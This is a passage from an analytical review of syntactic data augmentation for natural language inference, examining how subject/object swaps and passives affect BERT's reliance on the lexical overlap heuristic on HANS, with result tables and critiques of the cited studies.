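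Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, had already used swapped sentences to test whether the models or their training data were at fault, but they tested the models only on constructions included in training. They worked mainly with SNLI. From the entailed hypothesis "A woman is using a large umbrella", their program produced the passive "A large umbrella is being used by a woman", which keeps the label, and the reversed passive "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", which is labelled contradiction. Three models trained on plain SNLI got at most 5 per cent of the reversed passives right. With 39,482 reversed passives in the training data, ESIM got 98 per cent right and a pretrained Transformer 99 per cent, while DA, which ignores word order, got 50 per cent.

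The scores of 98 and 99 overstate what those two models learned, because many reversed sentences are absurd. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it recognised 96 per cent of the reversed passives. They then made a harder version from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, by swapping people's names. For example, "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" became "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name". The hypothesis-only classifier got 16 per cent of these right. After training with 3,154 of them, ESIM scored 62 per cent and the Transformer 75, though on a test set of only 69 examples.

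### How the algorithm builds a pair

MNLI comes with a parse tree for each sentence, and Min and colleagues used the trees to find hypotheses that they could turn around safely. The procedure has five steps:

1. Skip the telephone genre, where the parses are less reliable.
2. Look for a main clause whose verb phrase has exactly one noun phrase directly under it. This leaves out verbs with no object and verbs with two, as in "gave the lawyer a book".
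3. Reject the sentence if its subject or object is a personal pronoun, or if its verb is "be" or "have".
4. Exchange subject and object, keep the tense, and make the verb agree with its new subject. "The movie stars Matt Dillon and Gary Sinise" becomes "Matt Dillon and Gary Sinise star the movie".
5. Pair the new sentence with a premise and label the pair neutral, which counts as non-entailment on HANS.

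Min and colleagues do not explain the exclusions in the third step, but some reasons are easy to guess. A swapped pronoun would be in the wrong form ("me saw the lawyer"), and swapping the noun phrases in "The winner is Anna" would not change its meaning.

The premise in the fifth step can come from two places. The original-premise strategy pairs the swapped hypothesis with the original MNLI premise. This works only for entailed source pairs, because otherwise the program could not determine the new label. For example, a premise that contradicts "The actor paid the judge" may well entail "The judge paid the actor". The transformed-hypothesis strategy discards the MNLI premise and uses the original hypothesis as the premise and its swapped version as the hypothesis. The source pair can therefore have any label.

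Min and colleagues also tried passivization, which puts the hypothesis in the passive and by itself preserves its meaning. With the original premise, the new pair keeps the original label. With the transformed hypothesis, each source sentence yields two pairs, one with the correct passive (entailment) and one with the passive of the swapped sentence (non-entailment).

### One sentence through every strategy

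Min and colleagues use an entailed MNLI pair as their example. The premise is "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" and the hypothesis is "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos". The table shows what each strategy produces from this pair.

| Strategy | New premise | New hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, original premise | The MNLI premise | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection. | Non-entailment |
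| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | The MNLI hypothesis | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection. | Non-entailment |
| Passivization, original premise | The MNLI premise | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection. | Entailment |
| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | The MNLI hypothesis | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection. | Entailment |
| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | The MNLI hypothesis | This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos. | Non-entailment |
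| Random shuffling | The words of the MNLI premise in random order | collection This Grecos El small 16 contains | Random |

The combined strategy pools the inverted and passive pairs and discards a random half, leaving roughly equal numbers of each. Random shuffling is a control that tests whether BERT could learn, without grammatical examples, that no inference is reliable without word order.

The algorithm produces a lot of noisy data. Some swapped sentences are odd, such as "A lot of noise made the carriage", from "The carriage made a lot of noise". Some labels are wrong, because if the buyer met the seller, the seller very probably met the buyer. Kim and colleagues filtered out reciprocal verbs such as "meet" and "kiss" for this reason, but Min and colleagues kept them.

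They point out that the noise did not lower accuracy on MNLI. That is weak reassurance, since even the largest set is about 0.3 per cent of MNLI's training pairs, too few to move the MNLI score much even if many of the labels were wrong. The noise may still have lowered accuracy on HANS somewhat, and they did not train on a cleaned set for comparison.

### Runs, sizes and samples

Min and colleagues added each augmentation set, of 101, 405 or 1,215 examples, to the MNLI training data and fine-tuned BERT-base on the combined data for three epochs. The largest size is the number of pairs that the algorithm could find for inversion with the original premise, which is less than 1% of MNLI's entailed pairs. Other strategies could have produced more examples, but they kept the sets the same size to make the comparison fair.

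Min and colleagues trained five models for every combination of strategy and size, and fifteen for inversion with the transformed hypothesis, which did best. The baseline is the average of the 100 models from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, which were trained on MNLI alone. The researchers drew each set of added examples only once, so every model in a condition saw the same ones. Averaging over runs therefore reduces the effect of random initialisation, but not the effect of which examples were drawn. If the 405 swapped sentences were unusually instructive, all fifteen models benefited.

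### Results by strategy and set size

The table gives average accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap cases of HANS, where the unaugmented baseline is 0.28.

| Strategy | 101 examples | 405 examples | 1,215 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original premise** | | | |
| Inversion | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Passivization | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Combined | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| **Transformed hypothesis** | | | |
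| Inversion | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Passivization | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Combined | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Passivization, entailed pairs only | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Passivization, non-entailed pairs only | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| **Random shuffling** | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Accuracy on MNLI's development set was 0.84 in almost every condition, the same as without augmentation.

Inversion with the transformed hypothesis clearly works. Adding 405 examples, about 0.1 per cent of the training set, raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.71. The 100 baseline runs ranged from 0.06 to 0.54, so the average augmented model did better than the best of them. Only a modest part of the gain carried over to the other two heuristics, with accuracy rising from 0.05 to 0.25 on the non-entailed subsequence cases and from 0.13 to 0.23 on the constituent cases.

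The rest of the table is harder to interpret. With five runs per cell and a baseline this variable, a sequence such as 0.42, 0.25 and 0.36 is probably mostly noise. Min and colleagues conclude that passivization helped much less than inversion, which is true under the transformed-hypothesis strategy. Under the original-premise strategy, however, the largest passive set reached 0.54 and the largest inverted set only 0.44. They do not comment on this reversal, which is hard to explain because these passive pairs inherit their labels from MNLI and so do not systematically contradict the heuristic.

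They take the failure of random shuffling as a sign that the transformations must respect syntax. But the shuffled pairs, unlike the inverted ones, are ungrammatical and have random labels. Random labels cannot teach a model to reject anything. A stricter control would have paired an intact sentence with a scrambled copy of itself and always used the label non-entailment.

Which strategy does best also depends on the score. Inversion lowered BERT's accuracy on entailed cases much more than the combined strategy did. With 405 examples, the combined set has a two-label average of 0.78 on lexical overlap, compared with 0.74 for inversion alone, and 0.65 compared with 0.63 on all of HANS. The entailed passives in the combined set may have helped BERT keep predicting entailment when the hypothesis changes the word order. This result is tentative because the combined figures come from only five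 runs.

### Why pairs made from one sentence worked best

Min and colleagues do not say why the transformed hypothesis beat the original premise. The most likely reason is that only the transformed pairs contradict the overlap heuristic. In the transformed El Greco pair, the two sentences differ only in word order and the verb's ending, so a model that relies on overlap wrongly predicts entailment. In the pair that keeps the original premise, the hypothesis contains "contain", which the premise does not, so the heuristic does not apply and BERT can label the pair correctly without giving up the heuristic. The same must be true of most original-premise pairs, because only 2,158 of MNLI's roughly 131,000 entailed pairs have complete overlap.

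Because the swapped sentences are odd, BERT could learn to reject absurd hypotheses without comparing them with the premise, as the hypothesis-only classifier of Kim and colleagues did. Both strategies allow this, since they use the same swapped hypothesis. But rejecting absurd sentences doesn't help on HANS, where every noun is a plausible subject and object, so the jump from 0.28 to 0.71 must come from something BERT learned about how the two sentences relate. That could still be the shallow rule about identical words in a new order, but the rule doesn't apply to hypotheses shorter than their premises, and BERT also improved on several constructions with such hypotheses.

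The best-performing strategy starts from a single sentence, so it does not need an NLI corpus. Min and colleagues note that it could use any collection of text, which would make very large augmentation sets possible, although sentences from another domain might lower accuracy on MNLI.

### Why swaps beat passives

Min and colleagues conjecture that BERT may have learned to pay attention to word order only when a sentence contains markers of the passive, above all the word "by". The swapped sentences have no such markers, so BERT has only word order to rely on.

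A passive hypothesis also contains "by" and a form of "be" that its active premise lacks, so overlap is not complete and the pair is only an indirect counterexample. The mixture of labels seems less important, since accuracy still did not get above 0.45 when Min and colleagues trained only on the non-entailed passives.

More surprisingly, passivization did not help even on HANS's non-entailed passive cases. Accuracy there was 0.01 after training with the large passive set and 0.13 after training with the large inverted set. Part of the reason may be that the augmentation pairs have an active premise and a passive hypothesis, while the reverse is true of these HANS cases.

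### Why the gain flattens

Tripling the inverted set from 405 to 1,215 examples added only two points. Min and colleagues call the effect of this increase moderate and inconsistent across constructions, and say that understanding it would require testing smaller increments in set size.

Their own data allow slightly finer steps in set size. About half of each combined set is inverted pairs, and the passives had little effect by themselves. If we ignore the passives, the combined sets serve as three more inverted sets of roughly half the size.

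| Inverted pairs in training (approximate) | Source | Non-entailed lexical overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.28 |
| 50 | Combined, 101 | 0.32 |
| 101 | Inversion, 101 | 0.46 |
| 200 | Combined, 405 | 0.64 |
| 405 | Inversion, 405 | 0.71 |
| 600 | Combined, 1,215 | 0.71 |
| 1,215 | Inversion, 1,215 | 0.73 |

The curve is smooth, with a steep rise between 50 and 200 examples and little change from 405 onward. The inoculation method requires this kind of recovery curve, except that here the training examples come from outside the challenge set. Each point depends on a single draw of examples, and the passives may have some effect.

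The flat part probably means that BERT has learned all it can from swapped sentences. With 405 examples, it already got every subject/object swap in HANS right. The remaining errors were on other constructions, which more swaps do not address.

BERT's gains do not follow the change in label proportions among overlapping pairs. In plain MNLI, 89 per cent of the pairs with complete overlap support the heuristic. This share falls to about 82 per cent with 200 swapped pairs added, 76 per cent with 405 and 59 per cent with 1,215. BERT improved most while the share was still about 80 per cent, and hardly at all over the range where it fell most. So BERT did not simply adjust how often it answers "entailment" on overlapping pairs. It must have picked up some feature that distinguishes the swapped pairs, which may be grammatical or something shallower.

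### Swaps in another model and corpus

Ross, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Tailor*, repeated the augmentation with RoBERTa-base instead of BERT and SNLI instead of MNLI, training 20 models per condition. They also tested a more flexible way of swapping. Tailor is a text generator that writes a sentence from a description, which includes who acts, who is acted on and the tense of the verb. They exchanged who acts and who is acted on in the description. The added examples came to about 2 per cent of SNLI. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

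| Training data | SNLI | HANS, all | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 91.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 | 30.5 |
| With the swaps of Min and colleagues | 91.0 | 67.5 | 95.8 | 39.2 |
| With Tailor's swaps | 91.1 | 70.5 | 81.3 | 59.7 |

The method of Min and colleagues helped again, but much less. Averaged over all 15 non-entailed subcases, it raised BERT's accuracy by about 23 points in their own experiments, from 15 to 38 per cent, but raised RoBERTa's by under 9 with SNLI. SNLI's sentences describe photographs, and swapping the subject and object often makes them absurd, as in "A bike is riding a lady in shorts", so RoBERTa may have learned mostly to reject nonsense. That cannot fully explain the smaller gain, because this example comes from Tailor, whose swaps raised accuracy by 29 points.

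Ross and colleagues suggest that Tailor did better because it can swap any agent and patient, while the parse-based method accepts only certain sentence patterns. If so, the variety of the added sentences matters as well as their number. With Tailor, however, accuracy on entailed cases fell by almost 18 points, so the net gain on HANS was 5.8 points, only 3 more than with the simpler swaps.

*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) takes the argument for variety further, citing evidence that training on a narrow range of edits can make a model's biases worse. Instead of applying fixed transformations, it searches a large body of text for passages that suggest a different label and has GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, edit the training sentence accordingly. For example, "My taxes are $135" becomes "My taxes are probably over $135". Edits like this may make a model more robust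 in general, but they are less useful for choosing between the two explanations, because BERT's improvement on a construction is evidence of transfer only if the added examples did not contain it.

### Writing the sentence structure into the training data

*Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) uses a different kind of syntactic augmentation. It appends to each MNLI training sentence a short list of its verbs with their subjects and objects, without adding counterexamples or changing any labels. After "Someone takes the drink, then holds it", the list records that someone takes the drink and that someone holds it. Test sentences have no such list, so if BERT does better on HANS after this training, it has learned to attend to information that was already in the plain sentence.

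The effect on HANS was small. Over five runs, BERT's two-label average rose from 62.9 to 69.8 per cent on lexical overlap, from 52.1 to 53.5 on subsequence and from 56.0 to 58.3 on constituent. The lexical overlap gain is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 7.8 points, so it could be partly chance. Min and colleagues' 1,215 swapped pairs raised the same average from 62 to 75. With the lists, RoBERTa, which started at 83.3 on lexical overlap, got slightly worse on all three heuristics.

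Moosavi and colleagues also ran an experiment that complicates the explanation of where the heuristic comes from. In SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a sentence. Overlap does not help, since a classifier that uses only overlap features scores 26 per cent, about chance for four options. Yet when Moosavi and colleagues replaced one wrong ending with the premise, swapping its subject and object, BERT's accuracy fell from 81.1 per cent on the ordinary questions to 27.7 per cent. Many of these endings are nonsense, such as "a key holds up someone".

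So BERT favours overlapping sentences even when its fine-tuning data never rewarded that choice, and the skew in MNLI cannot be the only source of the heuristic. The result still fits the broader data-gap explanation, because SWAG's training questions do not show that word order matters either. Adding the lists of verbs, subjects and objects raised accuracy on the swapped endings to 47.1 per cent and lowered it on the ordinary questions by two points. RoBERTa, which had gained nothing on HANS, rose from 49.1 to 60.9 per cent on the swapped endings.

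## Which constructions the swapped sentences improved

BERT's average accuracy of 0.73 on the non-entailed lexical overlap cases covers five constructions, but the added sentences illustrate only one of them. Min and colleagues report accuracy on each of the thirty HANS subcases for their best strategy, which pairs an MNLI hypothesis with its swapped version.

### Gains on the non-entailed cases

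The table gives accuracy on the fifteen non-entailed subcases by number of added pairs, with one example of each.

| Construction | Premise | Hypothesis (does not follow) | 0 | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap** | | | | | | |
| Subject/object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0.19 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
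| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| **Subsequence** | | | | | | |
| Clause as object (NP/S) | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
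| Prepositional phrase on subject | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Relative clause on subject | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Shortened relative clause (MV/RR) | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
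| Verb without its object (NP/Z) | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| **Constituent** | | | | | | |
| Clause under a preposition | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Clause outside it | If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
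| Clause under a verb | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Disjunction | The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept. | The artist slept. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Adverb | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Accuracy roughly doubled on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions, although none of the added pairs was built to teach them. Lucky training runs cannot explain this, because the best of the 100 unaugmented models in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* scored 0.76, 0.67 and 0.72 on them, and the average model trained with 1,215 swaps scored higher on all three.

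Average accuracy on the subsequence cases rose from 0.05 to 0.23, and more than half of that gain came from one construction, NP/S, as in "The managers heard the secretary resigned". Accuracy on NP/S sentences rose from 0.02 to 0.50, and no unaugmented model had scored above 0.05 on them. Accuracy on the two constructions that attach a modifier to the subject rose by 11 and 6 points, but some unaugmented models matched the resulting averages.

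The constituent average rose only from 0.13 to 0.18. Most of these cases depend on how words such as "if", "or" and "probably" affect the clause beside them, and swapped sentences contain no information about that.

Tripling the set from 405 to 1,215 pairs improved accuracy on five of the fifteen constructions, three of them lexical overlap cases, and lowered it on nine, including all five constituent cases. Many of these changes are small, but they suggest that the extra swaps taught BERT something narrower than general attention to grammar.

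### More discerning, or readier to reject

A gain on the non-entailed cases may only mean that BERT now rejects more hypotheses of every kind. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) points out that a model guessing at random among MNLI's three labels would get about two-thirds of the non-entailed HANS cases right and one-third of the entailed ones. The score of 0.50 on "heard the secretary resigned" is still below that two-thirds.

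Accuracy on the entailed cases shows how much of the gain comes from better distinguishing entailment from non-entailment. Each table cell gives accuracy without added pairs, then with 1,215 added pairs. The averages across the two labels are calculated from Min and colleagues' figures.

| Cases | Entailed example | Entailed | Non-entailed | Two-label average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap, all** | | 0.96 → 0.77 | 0.28 → 0.73 | 0.62 → 0.75 |
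| Prepositional phrase | The tourists by the actor called the authors. → The tourists called the authors. | 1.00 → 0.86 | 0.41 → 0.89 | 0.70 → 0.88 |
| Relative clause | The actors that danced encouraged the author. → The actors encouraged the author. | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.33 → 0.83 | 0.66 → 0.86 |
| Conjunction | The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors. → The secretaries saw the actors. | 0.83 → 0.66 | 0.45 → 0.81 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
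| Passive | The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | 1.00 → 0.67 | 0.01 → 0.13 | 0.50 → 0.40 |
| **Subsequence, all** | | 0.99 → 0.85 | 0.05 → 0.23 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| Prepositional phrase | The authors called the judges near the doctor. → The authors called the judges. | 1.00 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| Relative clause | The artists avoided the actors that performed. → The artists avoided the actors. | 0.99 → 0.71 | 0.07 → 0.13 | 0.53 → 0.42 |
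| **Constituent, all** | | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.13 → 0.18 | 0.56 → 0.58 |

BERT became better at judging lexical overlap cases with prepositional phrases and relative clauses. It rejected many more of the wrong hypotheses and only a few more of the right ones, and the two-label averages rose by about 18 and 20 points. Conjunctions improved by about half as much, and BERT now rejects a third of the valid ones.

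On the subsequence cases, BERT gained 18 points on one label and lost 14 on the other, so its average barely changed. On the relative clauses among them, BERT trained on swapped sentences rejected 29 per cent of valid hypotheses, such as "The artists avoided the actors", but only 13 per cent of invalid ones, such as "The senator saw the actor". Always predicting "entailment" would give a better average on these cases.

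The swap subcase inflates the lexical overlap average because it resembles the training data and has no entailed counterpart. With that subcase excluded, augmentation raised accuracy on the non-entailed cases from 0.30 to 0.66, and the average of entailed and non-entailed accuracy from 0.63 to about 0.72. This gain of about nine points is the better measure of transfer within lexical overlap.

Min and colleagues interpret BERT's similar accuracies on entailed and non-entailed lexical overlap cases, 77 and 73 per cent, as a sign that the swaps kept it from adopting the heuristic. Across all of HANS, though, the same models get 86 per cent of the entailed cases right and 38 per cent of the non-entailed ones. The untrained readers McCoy and colleagues tested did about equally well on both labels.

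Most of the drop in accuracy on entailed cases came between 101 and 405 added pairs. With 101 pairs, accuracy on the non-entailed prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions was already 14 to 20 points higher than without augmentation, while accuracy on their entailed counterparts was only 1 to 5 points lower. This is the clearest evidence in the data that BERT was telling entailed cases from non-entailed ones. It still got nearly half the subject/object swaps wrong, so it had not simply memorised the added pattern and applied it everywhere.

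The shift towards rejection could be harmful even though the MNLI score stayed at 0.84. Only about 55 in 10,000 MNLI pairs are entailed pairs with complete overlap, so a model that wrongly rejected a quarter of them would lose less than 0.2 percentage points.

Other remedies for the overlap heuristic often, but not always, lower accuracy on entailed cases too. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, tested a method that trains BERT alongside a weaker model, so that BERT gains less from shortcuts the weaker model can find. It raised accuracy on non-entailed HANS cases from 29.3 to 62.2 per cent but lowered it on entailed cases from 98.5 to 71.6, so overall accuracy rose by only three points. In *UNMASK*, LEACE, which erases a chosen feature from a model's internal representations, did well on non-entailed cases but got only 72 per cent of entailed cases right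 with BERT and 59 per cent with RoBERTa. Every other method in that comparison stayed above 97 per cent on entailed cases.

### Grammar or word order

Min and colleagues conclude that the swaps lead BERT to "recruit abstract syntactic representations" that it already had from pretraining. Their main evidence is that BERT improved on constructions that were not in the added pairs.

BERT could get a good part of the same transfer from a much simpler rule, which is to reject a hypothesis whenever its nouns and verb come in a different order from the premise. Every swapped pair is an example of this rule. Judging by the printed examples, the rule also gives the right answer for prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions in the lexical overlap cases. For instance, "saw" comes before "athlete" in the premise "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge" but after it in the hypothesis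 "The athlete saw the judge".

The rule also accounts for several of the failures. It wrongly rejects entailed hypotheses that put a passive premise into the active voice or restate a relative clause, as when "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" is followed by "The judges saw the athlete". These two constructions lost 33 and 22 points, while the other entailed lexical overlap constructions lost 10 to 17. Subsequence and constituent hypotheses always keep the premise's order, so the rule doesn't help with them, and BERT improved little there.

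But BERT cannot have relied on word order alone. The next table groups the ten lexical overlap subcases by whether the hypothesis in the printed example keeps the premise's word order, and gives the share of hypotheses that BERT rejected, calculated from the subcase accuracies. HANS may contain versions of a subcase that the examples do not represent.

| Order of nouns and verb | Does the hypothesis follow? | Constructions | Rejected, 0 added pairs | Rejected, 1,215 added pairs |
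|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | No | Swap, prepositional phrase, relative clause, conjunction | 34% | 88% |
| Changed | Yes | Passive, restated relative clause | 1% | 28% |
| Kept | Yes | Prepositional phrase, relative clause, conjunction | 6% | 20% |
| Kept | No | Passive | 1% | 13% |

After augmentation, BERT rejected 88 per cent of the hypotheses in the first two rows that do not follow and 28 per cent of those that do, widening the gap from 33 points to 60. A model that looked only at word order would reject both groups equally often, so this is the best evidence that the swaps taught BERT more than to compare word order. The smaller gap before augmentation fits with BERT already having grammatical information but using it weakly.

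With enough surface cues, a model could still separate the first two rows without working out who did what. In the restated relative clauses, the words "the judges saw" appear together in the premise, so BERT may accept a hypothesis because its subject directly precedes its verb there. The passives contain other cues, "by" and a form of "be".

Prepositional phrases are a sharper test, because the same grammatical fact rules out two kinds of hypothesis. Given "The tourist by the manager saw the artists", a reader who knows that the tourist did the seeing will reject both "The artists saw the manager" and "The manager saw the artists". BERT rejected 89 per cent of hypotheses like the first, but only 23 per cent of those like the second, which are subsequence cases. If the swaps had taught BERT to use the structure of the premise, success on the first kind should have brought much more success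 on the second.

Min and colleagues suggest that BERT treats hypotheses that are unbroken stretches of the premise separately from other overlapping hypotheses, and that it may need added examples of them. This is plausible, since MNLI supports the subsequence heuristic even more strongly than lexical overlap in general. The suggestion is compatible with the data-gap explanation, because BERT could represent a sentence's structure and still not use it for hypotheses it has learned to label as entailed. But it weakens the broader claim that examples of one construction made BERT sensitive to syntax in general.

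The NP/S cases are the best evidence that the swapped sentences taught BERT more than sensitivity to word order. "The managers heard the secretary" keeps the premise's order, and its subject stands next to its verb, so neither cue would lead a model to reject it. BERT went from rejecting almost none of these hypotheses to rejecting half. Part of that increase must come from a general tendency to reject hypotheses that end early, since BERT also came to reject 29 per cent of the valid ones that drop a relative clause from the object and 21 per cent of those that drop a prepositional phrase. With those two constructions as the entailed counterpart, average accuracy across the two labels rose modestly, from 0.51 to 0.62.

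### Swaps and passives together

If BERT was partly learning to treat a change in word order as evidence against entailment, the entailed passives in the combined set should have helped, because they change the order and the hypothesis still follows. The table compares the combined set with swaps alone at 405 pairs, again with calculated averages for each heuristic.

| Training data | Entailed: lexical | Entailed: subseq. | Entailed: const. | Non-entailed: lexical | Non-entailed: subseq. | Non-entailed: const. | Two-label average: lexical | Two-label average: subseq. | Two-label average: const. | All of HANS |
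|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added pairs | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Swaps only | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Swaps and passives | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Compared with swaps alone, the combined set scored 7 points lower on the non-entailed lexical overlap cases and 15 points higher on the entailed ones. On the subsequence cases, the two sets had the same average across entailed and non-entailed examples. Swaps alone scored higher on the non-entailed subsequence cases, 0.25 against 0.13, entirely because the model answered "non-entailment" more often.

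Min and colleagues do not break the combined results down by subcase, but the 0.92 implies that BERT got more of the entailed passives right than the 67 per cent it managed after swaps alone. If it did no better on any of the other four entailed constructions than it did without augmentation, it must have got at least about 80 per cent of the entailed passives right.

The entailed passives may not be the only reason for the better balance. The combined set also contains only about 200 swaps instead of 405, so it may push BERT less towards rejection. This probably explains part of the difference, because with 101 swaps alone BERT still scored 0.93 on the entailed lexical overlap cases. But it scored only 0.46 on the non-entailed ones, so the combined set's 0.92 and 0.64 are better than a small number of swaps would suggest. A set of 200 swaps without passives would have shown how much the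 passives contributed.

### Why the passives got worse

Min and colleagues concede that their augmentation failed on passives, and suggest that BERT may not have learned a strong enough representation of them in pretraining. If so, a limit of the model would explain this failure.

The errors suggest another cause: rather than merely failing to transfer to passives, the swaps taught BERT to reject restatements that reverse the order of the nouns. In HANS, the correct restatement of "The student was stopped by the doctor" is "The doctor stopped the student", which reverses the nouns, while the wrong one, "The student stopped the doctor", keeps their order. After 1,215 swaps, BERT rejected 33 per cent of the correct restatements and 13 per cent of the wrong ones. Without augmentation it had accepted practically all of both, and its accuracy on the entailed passives never fell below 0.99 in 100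 runs. The swaps could have this effect whether or not BERT had learned the grammar of the passive in pretraining. McCoy and colleagues saw a similar failure in a different design: when they left entailed passives out of HANS-like training data, BERT got none of them right.

Studies of pretrained models' internal representations make it fairly safe to assume that BERT can tell subjects from objects in active sentences, but they do not settle what it knows about passives. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, tested sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef", in which the meanings of the words suggest the wrong roles. BERT's early layers mostly reflected the role a word usually has, but in the later layers word order was crucial to how the model represented these nouns. The subject/object swap requires this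 information, and BERT's perfect score after 405 examples fits well with the model already having it.

The evidence on passives is mixed. *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?* (2022) examined sentences with two objects, in which one noun names the thing given and another names the recipient. Pretrained models distinguished these two roles consistently in active and passive sentences, which suggests that they know something about how the passive rearranges a sentence. But the HANS passives require a model to tell the doer from the person acted on, which is a different distinction.

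*Deep Subjecthood* (2021) tested classifiers that used only the internal representations of multilingual BERT. They could separate subjects from objects in ordinary sentences, but did not clearly classify the subject of a passive such as "The lawyer was chased by a cat". The lawyer is the grammatical subject but also the one being chased, and the representations seem to mix the two roles. A model that starts from such a mixture might well need more than a little extra training to decide who chased whom.

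More recent models have trouble with passives as well. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested whether people and language models could generalize an invented verb, "blorked", between active and passive sentences. People were about equally accurate on both, while the language models were reliably less accurate on the passives. The study did not test inference or BERT, so it cannot explain the 0.13, but it makes it less likely that the passive was hard for BERT only because of something it learned from swapped sentences.

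## Leaving constructions out of the training data

BERT improved on relative clauses after training on swapped sentences, and this counted as transfer because the added pairs contained no relative clauses. Researchers can test for transfer with HANS-like data in the same way, by training on some constructions and testing only on others. A model that has only memorised templates should then fail, since the test templates were not in its training data.

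### Five experiments on the thirty subcases

McCoy and colleagues left constructions out of the training data to check the perfect scores that BERT and ESIM reached after training on all thirty subcases. In each of five experiments, they retrained their four models on MNLI plus HANS-like pairs from 24 subcases, then tested them on the other six. Each group of six had one entailed and one non-entailed construction per heuristic, and each subcase was withheld once.

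The table ranks the non-entailed constructions by BERT's accuracy when they were missing from the training data.

| Withheld construction | Heuristic | BERT, MNLI only | BERT, other 24 subcases added | ESIM, other 24 subcases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject/object swap | Lexical overlap | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clause under a preposition ("if", "unless") | Constituent | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
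| Clause under a verb ("said") | Constituent | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Prepositional phrase | Lexical overlap | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Relative clause on subject | Subsequence | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Relative clause | Lexical overlap | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Adverb ("probably") | Constituent | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Verb without its object (NP/Z) | Subsequence | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Disjunction | Constituent | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
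| Prepositional phrase on subject | Subsequence | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Clause outside "if" or "unless" | Constituent | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Clause as object (NP/S) | Subsequence | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Conjunction | Lexical overlap | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Shortened relative clause (MV/RR) | Subsequence | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Passive | Lexical overlap | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BERT scored 0.84 or more on seven constructions that were absent from the added data, so it did more than memorize templates. But it scored below 0.20 on five others, and it did worse on conjunctions than with no added data.

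BERT also lost accuracy on the entailed constructions when they were withheld, from about 0.97 to 0.73 on average. Across all thirty withheld constructions, its accuracy averaged over both labels was 0.64, compared with 0.55 after training on MNLI alone and 1.00 after training on every subcase. Most of the improvement over MNLI alone therefore depended on having seen the same constructions in training.

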